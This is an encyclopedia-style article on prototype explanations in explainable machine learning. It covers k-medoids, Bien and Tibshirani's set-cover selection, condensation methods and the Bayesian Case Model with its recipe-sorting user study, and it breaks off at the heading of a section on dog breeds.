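# Prototypical training examples as explanations of datasets and models

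## What prototype explanations are and how they are judged

A prototype explanation describes a dataset, or a machine-learning model trained on it, by showing people a small number of real examples. These examples, called prototypes, are each chosen to represent many others in a dataset, a class or a model's behaviour. The prototypes might be a dozen scans from a collection of handwritten digits or a dozen patients from a hospital's records. Prototype explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that aims to make models and data understandable to people. Other explanations in the field include heat maps over the pixels of an image and rankings of the input variables by importance.

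Prototypes are useful mostly because datasets are too large to inspect in full. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, imagine someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what the data are like. Nobody can look through even a million. A short list of actual images or words stays readable to a specialist in the domain, whereas an average, the usual statistical summary, may not. The average of a thousand photographs is a blur, and Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, point out that a weighted sum of several hundred English words means little to anyone. The length of the list is a matter of judgement, and *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) takes 1, 5, 10 and 25 training examples as sizes that a person can interpret.

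### Showing the data and showing the model

Someone who asks for ten examples may want to know what the data contain or what a trained classifier has learned. The answers can differ, because a model may ignore some of its training data and may treat two images as alike even though they look quite different to a person. Faithfulness to the data is how closely the prototype set reflects the distribution of the full dataset, and faithfulness to the model is how closely it reflects what the model computes.

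*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real training examples, reports that most prototype methods select their examples without using a model. These methods give an overview of the dataset. To explain a model, one can select prototypes using the model's outputs or internal representations, or build a model that makes its predictions by comparing each input with stored prototypes. A simpler option is to choose prototypes from the data alone and then run the model on them, which can show where it fails. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) instead describes prototypes as explanations of single decisions, which show the person affected which representative training cases their own case resembles.

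A prototype has to represent many examples at once, and it need not be any of the three other kinds of example found in the same literature. Nearest neighbours are the stored examples most similar to a given input. A counterfactual example is close to the input but gets a different prediction from the model. Removing an influential example from the training set would noticeably change the model or one of its outputs, and researchers estimate this effect with an influence score.

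Psychologists use the word "prototype" a little differently. Prototype theory holds that people carry an abstract average of each category, so that they count something as a bird if it is enough like the typical bird. The rival exemplar theory holds that people remember particular birds and compare new animals with those. Comparing with remembered examples takes more effort than comparing with an average, but it handles unusual members such as penguins better. Experiments have not settled which theory is right, and their results conflict even on whether exemplars serve people better early or late in learning a category. People seem likely to use a mixture of the two processes. A machine-learning prototype combines features of both theories, because it represents the category as a psychologist's prototype does but is an actual member of it, like an exemplar.

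Kim and colleagues expect examples to suit human thinking, citing research on how people such as firefighters reason from past cases. They also cite evidence that people over-generalise. For instance, someone shown ten typical street scenes, all in daylight, might conclude that the collection has no night scenes. Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex distribution, so they add criticisms, which are real examples chosen because the prototypes represent them poorly.

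### Similarity, search and labels

Any method for choosing prototypes needs a measure of how similar two examples are. Ordinary distance may be enough for numbers in a table. For images and text, researchers often measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents examples. The choice of measure affects what the prototypes explain. Distances between raw inputs carry information about the data and hardly any about the model, as Poché and colleagues note, whereas distances in the model's own embedding also depend on how the model represents the examples. Even then, a viewer can misread why two examples are close. Two red, round objects may be close together in the embedding because of their shape, but a person looking at them may assume that colour was the reason.

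A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two examples are and equals the inner product of their positions in some space, possibly one with very many dimensions. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²), for instance, gives 1 for two identical numbers, about 0.37 for numbers one unit apart and about 0.02 for numbers two units apart. Every kernel defines a distance, √(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)). Bien and Tibshirani use this distance to choose prototypes among protein sequences, which have no natural coordinates.

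Given a measure of similarity, selecting prototypes means searching for the set of examples with the best score. Exhaustive search is infeasible for all but tiny datasets, since there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten examples from a thousand. Many methods therefore use greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the example that improves the score most.

Prototype selection is unsupervised if it uses only the examples and supervised if it also uses their class labels. A supervised method can use the labels only to group the examples by class, then run an unsupervised method on each group. Or it can penalise a prototype for lying close to examples of other classes, as Bien and Tibshirani do in a version of the set-cover problem.

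### Seven points on a line

A very small dataset can illustrate these choices. Class A has points at 0, 1, 2 and 7, and class B has points at 4, 5 and 6. The A point at 7 is the awkward case because all of class B lies between it and the other A points.

The classic unsupervised method with real examples as its centres is k-medoids. The user fixes a number k, and the method looks for the k examples, or medoids, that make the following total as small as possible, an objective that *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (2020) calls the total deviation:

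total distance = sum over all examples of the distance to the closest medoid

With k = 2 and the labels ignored, there are 21 possible pairs. The pair 1 and 5 gives distances of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 for the seven points from left to right, a total of 6. The pair 1 and 6 also totals 6, and every other pair totals more. Ties go to the lower value, so the prototypes are 1 and 5.

Greedy selection alone would have missed them. It first picks the middle point, 4, which is the best single medoid with a total distance of 15, and then adds 1, which lowers the total to 8. Partitioning Around Medoids, the best-known algorithm for the problem, also starts greedily but then tries swapping each medoid for each of the other points. Replacing 4 with 5 lowers the total to 6, and no further swap reduces it.

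Splitting the data by label first and choosing one medoid per class again gives 1 and 5, although 1 and 2 tie in class A. Neither method selects the A at 7. That point is the obvious candidate for a criticism because it is 2 away from its nearest prototype, while every other point is at most 1 away.

The same two prototypes also show that an explanation can fit a model better than it fits the data. Suppose a classifier trained on the seven points labels points below 3 as A and points above 3 as B. Assigning each point to the closer prototype, 1 or 5, reproduces all seven of the classifier's labels, because the midpoint between the prototypes is 3. But it doesn't match the true class of one of the seven points, which is one of the four in class A.

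### Four yardsticks

That last count is an instance of nearest-prototype error. A nearest-prototype classifier gives a new case the label of its closest prototype, and the error is the share of cases that it labels wrongly, preferably cases that played no part in the selection. The measure is cheap and needs no human participants. The distance from each example to its nearest prototype is cheaper still, since it does not even need labels. One can add these distances up, as k-medoids does, or look at the largest of them, which is the quantity that a related method, k-center, minimises, as *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids* (2023) explains. For four pairs of prototypes on the seven points the figures are:

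| Prototypes | Total distance | Largest distance | Wrong labels (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Nearest-prototype error does not distinguish 1 and 5, which are in the middle of their groups, from 0 and 6, which are at the edges. The same problem arises beyond this toy data. Bien and Tibshirani observe that methods for condensing a dataset tend to keep examples on the boundary between classes, because those examples determine where a classifier changes its answer. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 may help locate that boundary but be a poor picture of either numeral. Bien and Tibshirani therefore treat classification error as a check that their prototypes are reasonable, and understanding the data as the goal. The error also does not measure whether a person comparing by eye would match new cases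 to the same prototypes as the computed distance does.

Distance has the opposite weakness, because it can fail to show that a set of prototypes leaves out a class. The pair 1 and 4 has the same total distance and the same largest distance as the pair 1 and 7, but 1 and 7 both come from class A, so a viewer who saw only those two would not learn that class B exists. Total distance can also give many ordinary cases more weight than a rare group, while the largest distance can depend on a single outlier. Neither measure determines how many prototypes to show, because adding a prototype never increases either distance. Any flaw in the underlying measure of similarity also affects both.

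Simulatability is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments on people making decisions with the help of AI and found that this kind of prediction test was the most common objective measure of understanding, used in thirteen studies. For a dataset without a model, the equivalent test is to have people assign a new example to the right group.

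A raw score on such a test means little, since people can often guess what a competent classifier will answer without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests people's predictions before and after they see the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show why this baseline matters in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which used language models in place of people. They balanced the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, the simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Explanations added only small gains. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" did not solve the problem, because the best score then went to a sham explanation that only revealed which class each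 label stood for. The study did not test people or prototypes, but the concern carries over, since anyone who can read numerals will predict most of a digit classifier's answers without seeing a prototype. Simulatability tests also don't show whether people can tell when the model is wrong, or whether understanding it improves their decisions.

The easiest evidence to collect is which explanations people say they like, trust or find satisfying. The 2023 survey by Poché and colleagues reports that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations. But an explanation can convince people without informing them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security benefits. During practice, a third of them received useful written explanations, a third received empty ones that only looked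 like explanations, and a third received none. On a later test without help, the group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones, yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. The group with useful explanations also earned significantly more bonus money than the group with none, but its errors were not significantly smaller. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) similarly found that useful explanations led to higher scores but no significant difference in survey answers.

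Both experiments used text. Examples might fare differently, but there is no obvious reason why a pleasing set of pictures would be less prone to this effect than a pleasing paragraph. The timing of the question also matters. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of explanations for group recommendations, participants rated their own understanding lower after completing six tasks that tested it than they had before.

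## Handwritten digits: covering each class with its own examples

Bien and Tibshirani demonstrated their method mainly on handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. The dataset has 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, each in greyscale, 16 by 16 pixels, and labelled from 0 to 9. They wanted a short list of real images for each numeral showing how people write it. Their method penalises closeness to other classes, so a 7 that could pass for a 1 is unlikely to become a prototype.

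The method first appeared as the "prototype vector machine" in *Classification by Set Cover* (2009), which gave interpretability and classification as the two main reasons for wanting prototypes. The 2011 version puts interpretability first.

### From three wishes to an integer program

Bien and Tibshirani want every training example to have a prototype of its own class nearby and no prototype of another class nearby, with as few prototypes as possible. "Nearby" means less than a fixed distance ε away, so each prototype covers the examples inside a ball of radius ε around it.

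The first and third wishes alone make a set-cover problem, where the task is to find the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item. Here the items are the examples of one class, and the sets are the balls. The second wish can conflict with full coverage, because some examples have close neighbours from other classes. Bien and Tibshirani therefore use a variant called prize-collecting set cover, which allows an example to stay uncovered but adds a penalty for it.

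They write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose main variables must be whole numbers. The variable α(j, l) is 1 if example j serves as a prototype for class l, and 0 otherwise. Two more variables for each example i record violations of the first two wishes. If no prototype of its own class covers the example, ξ(i) is 1, and η(i) counts the prototypes of other classes that do cover it. The program is:

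minimise Σ ξ(i) + Σ η(i) + λ Σ α(j, l)

subject to, for every training example i:

number of own-class prototypes within ε of i ≥ 1 − ξ(i)

number of other-class prototypes within ε of i ≤ η(i)

ξ and η are called slack variables because they let a constraint be violated in return for a penalty. Each prototype adds a penalty of λ, which Bien and Tibshirani usually set to 1/n for n training examples. At that value, the number of prototypes only breaks ties between sets that do equally well on the other two goals. This leaves only the radius ε to tune, which can be done with cross-validation, by repeatedly holding out part of the training data and measuring the error on it.

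Although the program deals with all the classes at once, it separates into one problem per class. In the best solution η(i) is never larger than the count it has to match, since a larger value would only add cost. One can therefore add up the penalties for wrong coverage prototype by prototype instead of example by example. Making example j a prototype for class l then costs

λ + number of examples of other classes within ε of j

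This cost depends on where the other classes' examples lie, but not on which of them become prototypes. The prototypes chosen for the 7s therefore don't affect those chosen for the 1s, and each class has its own prize-collecting set-cover problem.

### Rounding and greedy selection

Set cover is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Bien and Tibshirani offer two approximate solvers. One allows an example to be a fraction of a prototype, such as 0.3, which turns the problem into a linear program that standard software can solve. The solver then treats each fraction as the probability of selecting that example as a prototype. For a class of m examples, it makes 2 log m rounds of random draws and keeps every prototype selected in any round. If the result breaks a constraint, or its objective value is more than 2 log m times the linear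 program's minimum, the solver starts again, which happens less than half the time. The linear program's minimum is never above the true minimum, so the final objective value is at most 2 log m times the true minimum. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 14 for a class of 1,000 images if the logarithm is natural.

Bien and Tibshirani prefer greedy selection, which is computationally easier, involves no chance and puts the prototypes in order. At each step it scores every pairing of an example with a class:

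gain = examples of the class newly covered − examples of other classes in the ball − λ

It adds the pairing with the largest gain and stops when no gain is positive.

The seven points on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 7 and class B at 4, 5 and 6, illustrate the rule. Let ε be 1.5 and λ be 1/7. A ball around 1 covers three A points and no B point, for a gain of 3 − 1/7, or about 2.86. A ball around 5 covers all three B points and no A point, for the same gain. Greedy selection takes these two first, which leaves only the A point at 7 uncovered. A ball around 7 would cover that point but also the B point at 6, so the gain would be 1 − 1 − 1/7 = −1/7, and selection stops. No other set of prototypes has a lower total penalty.

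K-medoids also chose 1 and 5, but only because the user had asked for two medoids. Bien and Tibshirani's method doesn't fix the number of prototypes in advance. It leaves the point at 7 without a prototype because of the neighbouring B point at 6, and if that B point were removed, 7 would become a third prototype. The number of prototypes depends just as much on the radius. At any radius below 1, each ball covers only its own centre, so all seven points become prototypes.

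### The postal digits

For the digits, Bien and Tibshirani measured similarity with tangent distance, which allows for small differences in orientation and stroke thickness. They tried a range of radii and classified the test images by their nearest prototype. The most accurate set had 3,372 prototypes and a test error of 2.49%, against 3.09% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, which compares each new image with all 7,291 training images. That is 50 wrong answers instead of 62. Bien and Tibshirani acknowledge that choosing the lowest test error gives a biased estimate. They also mention an earlier study that reported 2.6% for the nearest-neighbour rule on the same data, which would be 52 wrong answers. A safer conclusion is that nearest-neighbour classification is about as accurate with fewer than half of the training images as with all of them.

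The most accurate set on this dataset has 3,372 images, far too many to serve as an explanation, and most of them are hardly prototypes in the ordinary sense. After greedy selection had added 458 images, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only one new training image, itself. Adding such an image still improves the score as long as λ is below 1 and no image of another digit lies in its ball. A λ above 1 would have kept these images out, but the test error kept falling as λ decreased.

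For display, Bien and Tibshirani picked a radius that gave about 100 prototypes. They compared these with 100 averages, ten for each digit, and found the prototypes, which are real images, sharper and more varied. They also printed the first 88 of the 3,372 prototypes in the order of selection. The first is a 1 that covers 986 of the 1,005 training 1s, along with four images of other digits. The 7s include some with a serif and some without. The 2.49% error is for the full set of 3,372, so it doesn't measure either short list. Bien and Tibshirani ran no test with people, so the claim that these lists help a reader is based on their own inspection of the pictures.

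The number of prototypes per class also indicates how varied the class is. The set of 3,372 includes only 7 of the 1,005 ones, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros and 661 of the 731 twos. Every ball has the same radius, so a numeral that people write in many ways needs more balls to cover it. The average distance between two ones is less than half that for any other digit. The number of medoids in K-medoids cannot show this variation, because the user chooses it for each class. An older method by Priebe and colleagues would not show it either, because it lets a ball grow until it reaches too many examples of other classes. One large ball could then cover a whole class that lies far from the others, however varied its members are.

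The penalty for wrong coverage can keep ambiguous digits, such as 7s that look like 1s, off the list of prototypes. The list then makes the numerals look more distinct than they are, which misleads anyone who wants to know what the data contain. One remedy is to show such digits separately, as criticisms.

### Proteins, patients and census records

The program uses only the distances between examples, so Bien and Tibshirani could also run it on their protein data. Of the 1,708 sequences, 45 belonged to a particular family. Two sequences counted as similar if they shared many short stretches, allowing for a few mismatches. The lowest cross-validated error was 1.76%, or about 30 proteins, with about 870 prototypes. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, had the same error with the same similarity measure. Always answering "not in the family" would get 45 wrong, so the error rate is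 low in large part because the family is rare.

Whole clusters of similar proteins in the smaller class had no prototype, because every member had too many proteins of the other class within ε. Ordinary set cover would have put at least one prototype in each cluster.

Bien and Tibshirani also tried six small tabular datasets, training on two thirds of each and testing on the rest. They compared their method with the nearest-neighbour rule on all the training data and with k-medoids run separately on each class. These are the test errors, with the number of stored examples in brackets, when distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two rows:

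| Dataset | All training data | Bien and Tibshirani | K-medoids per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 31.6% (512) | 26.6% (5) | 34.4% (60) |
| Glass | 32.4% (143) | 47.9% (17) | 38.0% (24) |
| Heart | 23.3% (180) | 13.3% (4) | 24.4% (20) |
| Liver | 41.7% (230) | 32.2% (13) | 48.7% (52) |
| Vowel | 1.7% (352) | 1.7% (352) | 4.0% (165) |
| Wine | 3.4% (119) | 6.8% (3) | 1.7% (39) |

Five of the six sets are short enough to read, and on the heart data four patients classify new cases better than all 180 do. K-medoids uses labels only to separate the data by class. Compared with it, taking the other classes into account gave lower errors with far fewer examples on diabetes, heart and liver, but higher errors on glass and wine. Each figure comes from a single random split, and some of the gaps are tiny. On the wine data, 6.8% and 3.4% correspond to four and two wrong answers. The heart result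 also depends on the distance used. With ordinary straight-line distance, the method chose six patients and had a 21.1% error rate, the same as the nearest-neighbour rule.

A software tutorial, Seldon's *ProtoSelect on Adult Census and CIFAR10*, runs the method on 1,000 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Twenty prototypes classified 81.3% of the test records correctly, against an average of 72.3% for ten random sets of the same size. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because about three quarters of the people in this dataset are in the lower income group, so always guessing that group would do slightly better than 72.3%.

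The six prototypes for high earners classify reasonably well, but they are not typical of the group. All six are white married men, five have capital gains, and one is a 90-year-old who works 72 hours a week. A likely reason is that more ordinary high earners have too many lower earners close to them, so the penalty for covering lower earners favours unusual cases farther away.

The tutorial also covers 1,000 small photographs from the ten-category CIFAR-10 collection. Seldon allowed up to 50 prototypes, and the method stopped at 31, with 87.0% accuracy against 77.3% for random sets. Two prototypes were enough for aeroplanes, while cars needed at least six. But the distances came from the hidden layer of a network trained to classify these same categories, so the count may reflect how the network represents cars as much as how varied the photographs are.

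### Why methods built for speed keep other examples

The nearest-neighbour rule is slow on large datasets because it compares every new case with every stored example. Researchers in instance selection look for a smaller set of examples that gives nearly the same answers. *Improved Learning with Structure* (Ganian, Vasilakis and Wietheger, 2026) traces the classic version of the problem to Hart, who in 1968 asked for the smallest consistent subset. A subset is consistent if every training example has the same label as the subset member nearest to it.

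Hart's practical method is the condensed nearest neighbour rule, described in *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025). It starts by keeping one random example, then goes through the others and classifies each by the closest example kept so far. If the predicted label is wrong, it keeps that example too. It repeats this until a full pass adds no examples.

Suppose the rule starts with the point at 2 in the seven-point dataset and scans left to right. The first pass adds 4 and 7. The second adds 6, whose closest kept point is now the A at 7, and the third adds nothing. The result is 2, 4, 6 and 7, the points on either side of the two places where the label changes. It includes neither of Bien and Tibshirani's prototypes, 1 and 5. A different start can give a slightly different set, but every consistent subset must contain the 7, because all the B points are closer to it than any other A point is.

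A person needs examples from the middle of a class to see what the class looks like, but dropping them does little harm to a nearest-neighbor classifier. *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) points out that most new cases lie far from examples of any other class, so a kept example at the edge of their own class, even a rather distant one, will usually give them the right label.

*Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck, 2025) describes a "boundary-proximity principle", according to which examples near a class boundary contribute more to classification. The paper treats this principle as common to all prototype methods, including set cover. But the principle does not fit Bien and Tibshirani's program, in which every example of another class inside a candidate's ball counts against that candidate. Their method treats awkward points more like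 the edited nearest neighbour rule, which discards any example that its own nearest neighbours misclassify. With three neighbours, that rule would remove only the 7 from the seven points.

Eckert and colleagues compared nine selection methods, though not Bien and Tibshirani's, on 15 datasets of 150 to 6,430 examples. Condensation removed 77% of the training data on average. They also repeated each selection on ten overlapping versions of the training data. Of the examples that condensation chose in either of two runs, only 17% on average appeared in both. A classifier may work equally well with either selection, but being chosen does not show that an example has any special standing in the data.

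Recent condensation methods still aim for speed. *Randomized Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) reports results on a dataset of 60,000 examples from electricity grids. An existing method kept 5% of them, about 3,000, with an error of 4.7%. The new method kept 14% and had an error of 7.2%, but compressed the dataset almost 500 times faster. A computer can easily handle thousands of stored examples, and neither set was meant for a person to read.

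### Solving the problem exactly

Hart's problem is NP-hard even for points in ordinary space. Ganian and colleagues give an exact algorithm that is efficient when there are few classes and the distances come from a tree-like network, such as a road map with few loops. Most datasets lack this structure because every pair of examples has its own distance.

General-purpose solvers are an alternative to greedy selection for Bien and Tibshirani's integer program. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, better algorithms and hardware have made the leading integer-program solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. The survey's version of the program has one yes-or-no variable per example, so an example can represent only its own class. The original lets an example represent any class, so prototypes can also come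 from unlabelled examples.

With greedy selection, an example may be missing because the objective counts against it or because the search made a poor early choice. An exact solver would rule out the second explanation, but it would not improve the objective. Another formulation in the survey, which Carrizosa and colleagues proposed in 2007, fixes the number of prototypes and minimises the classification errors. Even an exact solution to that problem may consist of examples at the edges of their groups, like the pair 0 and 6 in the seven-point data.

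In 2022 Carrizosa and colleagues adapted the covering idea to data that a clustering algorithm has already divided into groups. Their program has two objectives: to cover as many members of each cluster as possible with that cluster's own prototypes, and to cover as few examples from other clusters as possible. The clusters replace the class labels, so nobody has to label the examples.

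## Recipes: prototypes found without labels

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) finds clusters and prototypes at the same time, so that each can influence the other, instead of starting from finished clusters. The model divides unlabelled examples into clusters, picks one real example as each cluster's prototype, and marks the features that make that prototype typical. In a collection of recipes, it found a cluster of chilis whose prototype was a "Generic chili recipe" with ten ingredients, of which it marked beer, chili powder and tomato.

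The Bayesian Case Model gives each cluster its own set of relevant features, because a good example need not resemble a new case in every way. Someone who shares your taste in horror films is a useful guide to horror films, even if you disagree about cartoons. K-medoids cannot make this distinction, because it compares examples by a single distance that covers all the features.

### From prototypes to recipes

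The Bayesian Case Model is a generative model, which means it describes the data as the result of a series of random draws. Recipes aren't actually written this way, but the description gives the data a probability under any proposed set of clusters, so one can search for clusters that make the data probable.

The user sets the number of clusters. For simplicity, each ingredient in this example is a feature with two values, present and absent. The model can also handle features with more values, such as colours.

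For each cluster, the model draws a prototype from the dataset, with every example equally likely. Each feature then has probability q of being marked.

Each cluster also needs a probability for every value of every feature. These probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities that add up to 1. It takes a weight for each value, and values with larger weights tend to get larger probabilities. The weights are:

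λ(1 + c) for the prototype's own value, if the feature is on

λ for every other value, and for all values if the feature is off

Kim, Rudin and Shah mostly used λ = 1 and c = 50. With these values, if tomato is on in the chili cluster, "present" has a weight of 51 and "absent" a weight of 1. The probability of tomato is then 51/52 on average, or about 98%, so recipes in the cluster nearly always match the prototype on tomato. If cumin is off, both of its values have a weight of 1. The prototype then doesn't affect the probability of cumin, which is 50% on average but could be anything between 0 and 1.

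Finally, to build each recipe, the model draws a set of proportions, such as 90% chili and 10% pasta. For each ingredient, it picks a cluster according to these proportions, then uses that cluster's probability to decide whether the ingredient is present. One recipe can therefore take its chili powder from the chili cluster and its basil from the pasta cluster. Another setting, α, controls the amount of mixing, and a small α makes most recipes come almost entirely from one cluster.

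### Working backwards from the ingredients

The data contain only the finished recipes, so Kim, Rudin and Shah use Gibbs sampling to infer the prototypes, the switches and the cluster behind each ingredient. Gibbs sampling starts with a guess for every unknown, then updates them one at a time. For each one, it holds the others fixed, computes the probability of each possible value, and draws a new value according to those probabilities. Over many rounds, the draws tend towards combinations that explain the data well.

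Suppose we want to infer which cluster the tomato in a particular stew came from. The chili cluster is more probable if many of the stew's other ingredients are currently assigned to it and if tomato is common among its recipes. It is more probable still if tomato is on and the chili prototype contains tomato.

Whether tomato should be on depends on how often the cluster's recipes match its prototype on that ingredient. For example, ten recipes might have tomato entries that all belong to the chili cluster. With the weights above and q = 0.5, "on" is about nine times as probable as "off" if all ten contain tomato, as the prototype does. If nine do, the odds are about 3 to 2 in favour of "on", and if eight do, they are about 4 to 1 against.

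The sampler also redraws the prototype, favouring recipes that have the cluster's usual values on the features that are on. The other features make no difference, so if two recipes match on the features that are on, the choice between them is arbitrary, however much they differ elsewhere.

The model's rule rewards agreement within a cluster, so a marked feature doesn't necessarily distinguish that cluster from the others. The model marked tomato in both its pasta and chili prototypes. In a spiced punch, it marked the lemon, orange and pineapple juice but not the sugar, water or cloves, which is closer to how a person would describe punch. Both results are consistent with the rule.

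### Digits without their labels

On handwritten digits, the marked features are pixels, and many of them are blank. For example, a 7 is partly defined by blank pixels on the left, where a 9 would have its loop. A list of the most common features might well leave out these blank pixels.

To measure accuracy, Kim, Rudin and Shah trained a support vector machine to predict each image's digit from its cluster proportions. With 70 images of each digit, it was right 77% of the time. Its 23% error rate is far higher than Bien and Tibshirani's 2.49%, but they used thousands of prototypes and this model had ten clusters, so the lack of labels is only one possible reason for the gap.

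The test may have used labels even before the classification step. According to the description of the set-up, half of the labels were incorrect at the start of sampling. If the other half were correct, the sampler began with partly correct clusters, and 77% may overstate what it would achieve from the images alone.

Without labels, the model can give two numerals the same prototype. In *Latent Case Model* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, Kim, Rudin and Shah report that 3s and 5s usually ended up in the same cluster because they share many pixel values. According to the later version, the model learns to separate them. When the two numerals share a cluster, one prototype has to represent both, an error that cannot happen if the data are first split by label.

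### Twenty-four people sort recipes

Kim, Rudin and Shah also tested whether the prototypes help people, comparing them with the output of Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), the best-known topic model. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and users usually see each group, or topic, as a list of its most probable words. The test used ingredients in place of words.

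A list of the most common features can describe something that does not exist. MIT News, in *Computers that teach by example*, gives the example of a population in which registered Democrats are the largest group by party, but people who voted in the last Republican primary are the largest group by primary voting. The list would describe the typical voter as a Democrat who voted in the Republican primary. A prototype is a real voter, so it is unlikely to combine the two.

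Each of the 24 participants assigned 16 new recipes to clusters, choosing from four to six clusters each time. They saw the new recipe's ingredients but not its name or instructions. One recipe included peach, cream cheese, sour cream, egg and flour. One of the four clusters to choose from had an example with crackers, cream cheese, sour cream, egg and pie filling.

Each participant saw the clusters described by their prototypes' ingredients for eight of the recipes, and by LDA's top ingredients for the other eight. Half of the participants started with the prototypes and half with the LDA lists, to balance out any effect of practice. Each LDA list had as many ingredients as the corresponding prototype.

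| | Prototype's ingredients | Top ingredients from LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85.9% | 71.3% |
| Approximate count, of 192 | 165 | 137 |

The difference is 14.6 percentage points, or about 20% in relative terms, which is the figure MIT News reported. Participants took 32 seconds per question on average. They spent 3% longer on the prototypes, but this was not statistically significant. Their stated preferences did not differ significantly either.

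The gap in participants' scores came from how the clusters were presented, not from poor LDA clusters. Kim, Rudin and Shah reran LDA from different starting points until its clusters were recognisable, and two people then labelled the recipes by hand. Their labels agreed with each other and with both models' assignments.

The reported test statistic, 12.15, matches a calculation that treats all 384 answers as independent. They were not independent, because each person gave 16 of them and the questions drew on a limited set of clusters. This makes the p-value less reliable, though a gap of about 28 correct answers is large for a study of this size.

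### A whole recipe against a list

The two formats differed in content as well as method, since one was a complete recipe and the other a set of frequent ingredients. The participants knew this. In a reply to the peer reviewers of NIPS, the conference that published the paper, Kim, Rudin and Shah say they introduced the prototypes as an "example recipe" and the lists as "typical ingredients". A participant who recognises an example as chili can sort new recipes using what they already know about chili. Any recognisable recipe would help in this way, even if the model had not chosen it.

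One reviewer suggested a fairer comparison, in which LDA would also be represented by real recipes, the most probable one under each topic. The study did not include this comparison, or one with a chili recipe picked at random from the cluster. The study is good evidence that a real example can explain a cluster of recipes better than a list of common ingredients, but it provides no evidence that this model chooses better examples than a simpler method would.

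Participants saw the prototypes without the marks, so the experiment did not test the marks. The paper's introduction nevertheless cites the experiments as showing that both the prototypes and the marked features give people meaningful feedback. The marks could well have improved the scores further, since an unmarked chili recipe does not show that beer matters to the cluster and onion does not. But they could also have led people to ignore useful ingredients, or to rely on tomato when choosing between chili and pasta.

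Research on how people learn to classify rocks suggests that adding feature descriptions to examples could help or hinder learning. The descriptions may direct learners to the differences that matter, or they may narrow attention too much when a category depends on many features at once. *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning* describes the evidence as inconclusive. In machine learning, *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) could find no substantial user study on whether highlighting features in example cases has a useful effect. New versions continue to appear, such as the method in *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), which highlights the important features that a case shares with its nearest prototype.

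Kim, Rudin and Shah infer from the questionnaires that participants had no insight into how much better they did with the prototypes. Similarly, in the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, satisfaction ratings did not reflect a difference in performance. The questionnaire result is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because a modest preference could have gone undetected with 24 people, and a person may like a short list of ingredients for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Still, a study that measured only preference would have found no difference between the two formats.

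### Examples and keywords together

Later work on topic models has moved towards showing people both documents and keywords. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) gave people seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, asked them to name the category, and then had them rate how well other documents fitted it. LDA did at least as well as two newer models. For LDA's topics, agreement between people on these ratings averaged 0.71 for Wikipedia articles but 0.31 for summaries of US legislation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

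Everyone in that study saw both documents and keywords, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. But the low agreement on legislation suggests that the recipe result may not carry over to every kind of data. Kim, Rudin and Shah chose recipes because sorting them needs no special training. People who don't already know the categories may get much less from a single example.

One prototype per cluster can also be too coarse for explaining individual cases. *Bayesian Patchworks* (Moghaddass and Rudin, 2018) develops a related supervised model for medical records. A patient with a heart condition and a sports injury can be matched to one past patient for the heart condition and another for the injury. The relevant features can differ for every pair of patients, and the matching past patients also vote on the diagnosis. This explains each patient in more detail, but there is no longer a short,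 fixed list of prototypes that could summarise the whole dataset.

*iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) instead kept the prototypes and let users change both them and the marked features. After making changes, participants in a 24-person experiment with simple shapes agreed more strongly that the clusters matched the grouping they wanted. They had adjusted the clusters for that purpose, so the result is better evidence that the controls worked than that participants learned anything from the prototypes.

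A pilot closer to real use involved three teachers of introductory Python, who grouped students' programs before writing a grading rubric. Each group had one program as its prototype, with the important keywords marked. One teacher found that seeing a keyword inside actual code helped her work out what the students were trying to do. But even a single outlier in a group caused confusion, because the prototype and its keywords describe only what most of the programs have in common.

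## Dog breeds: adding the examples that prototypes miss

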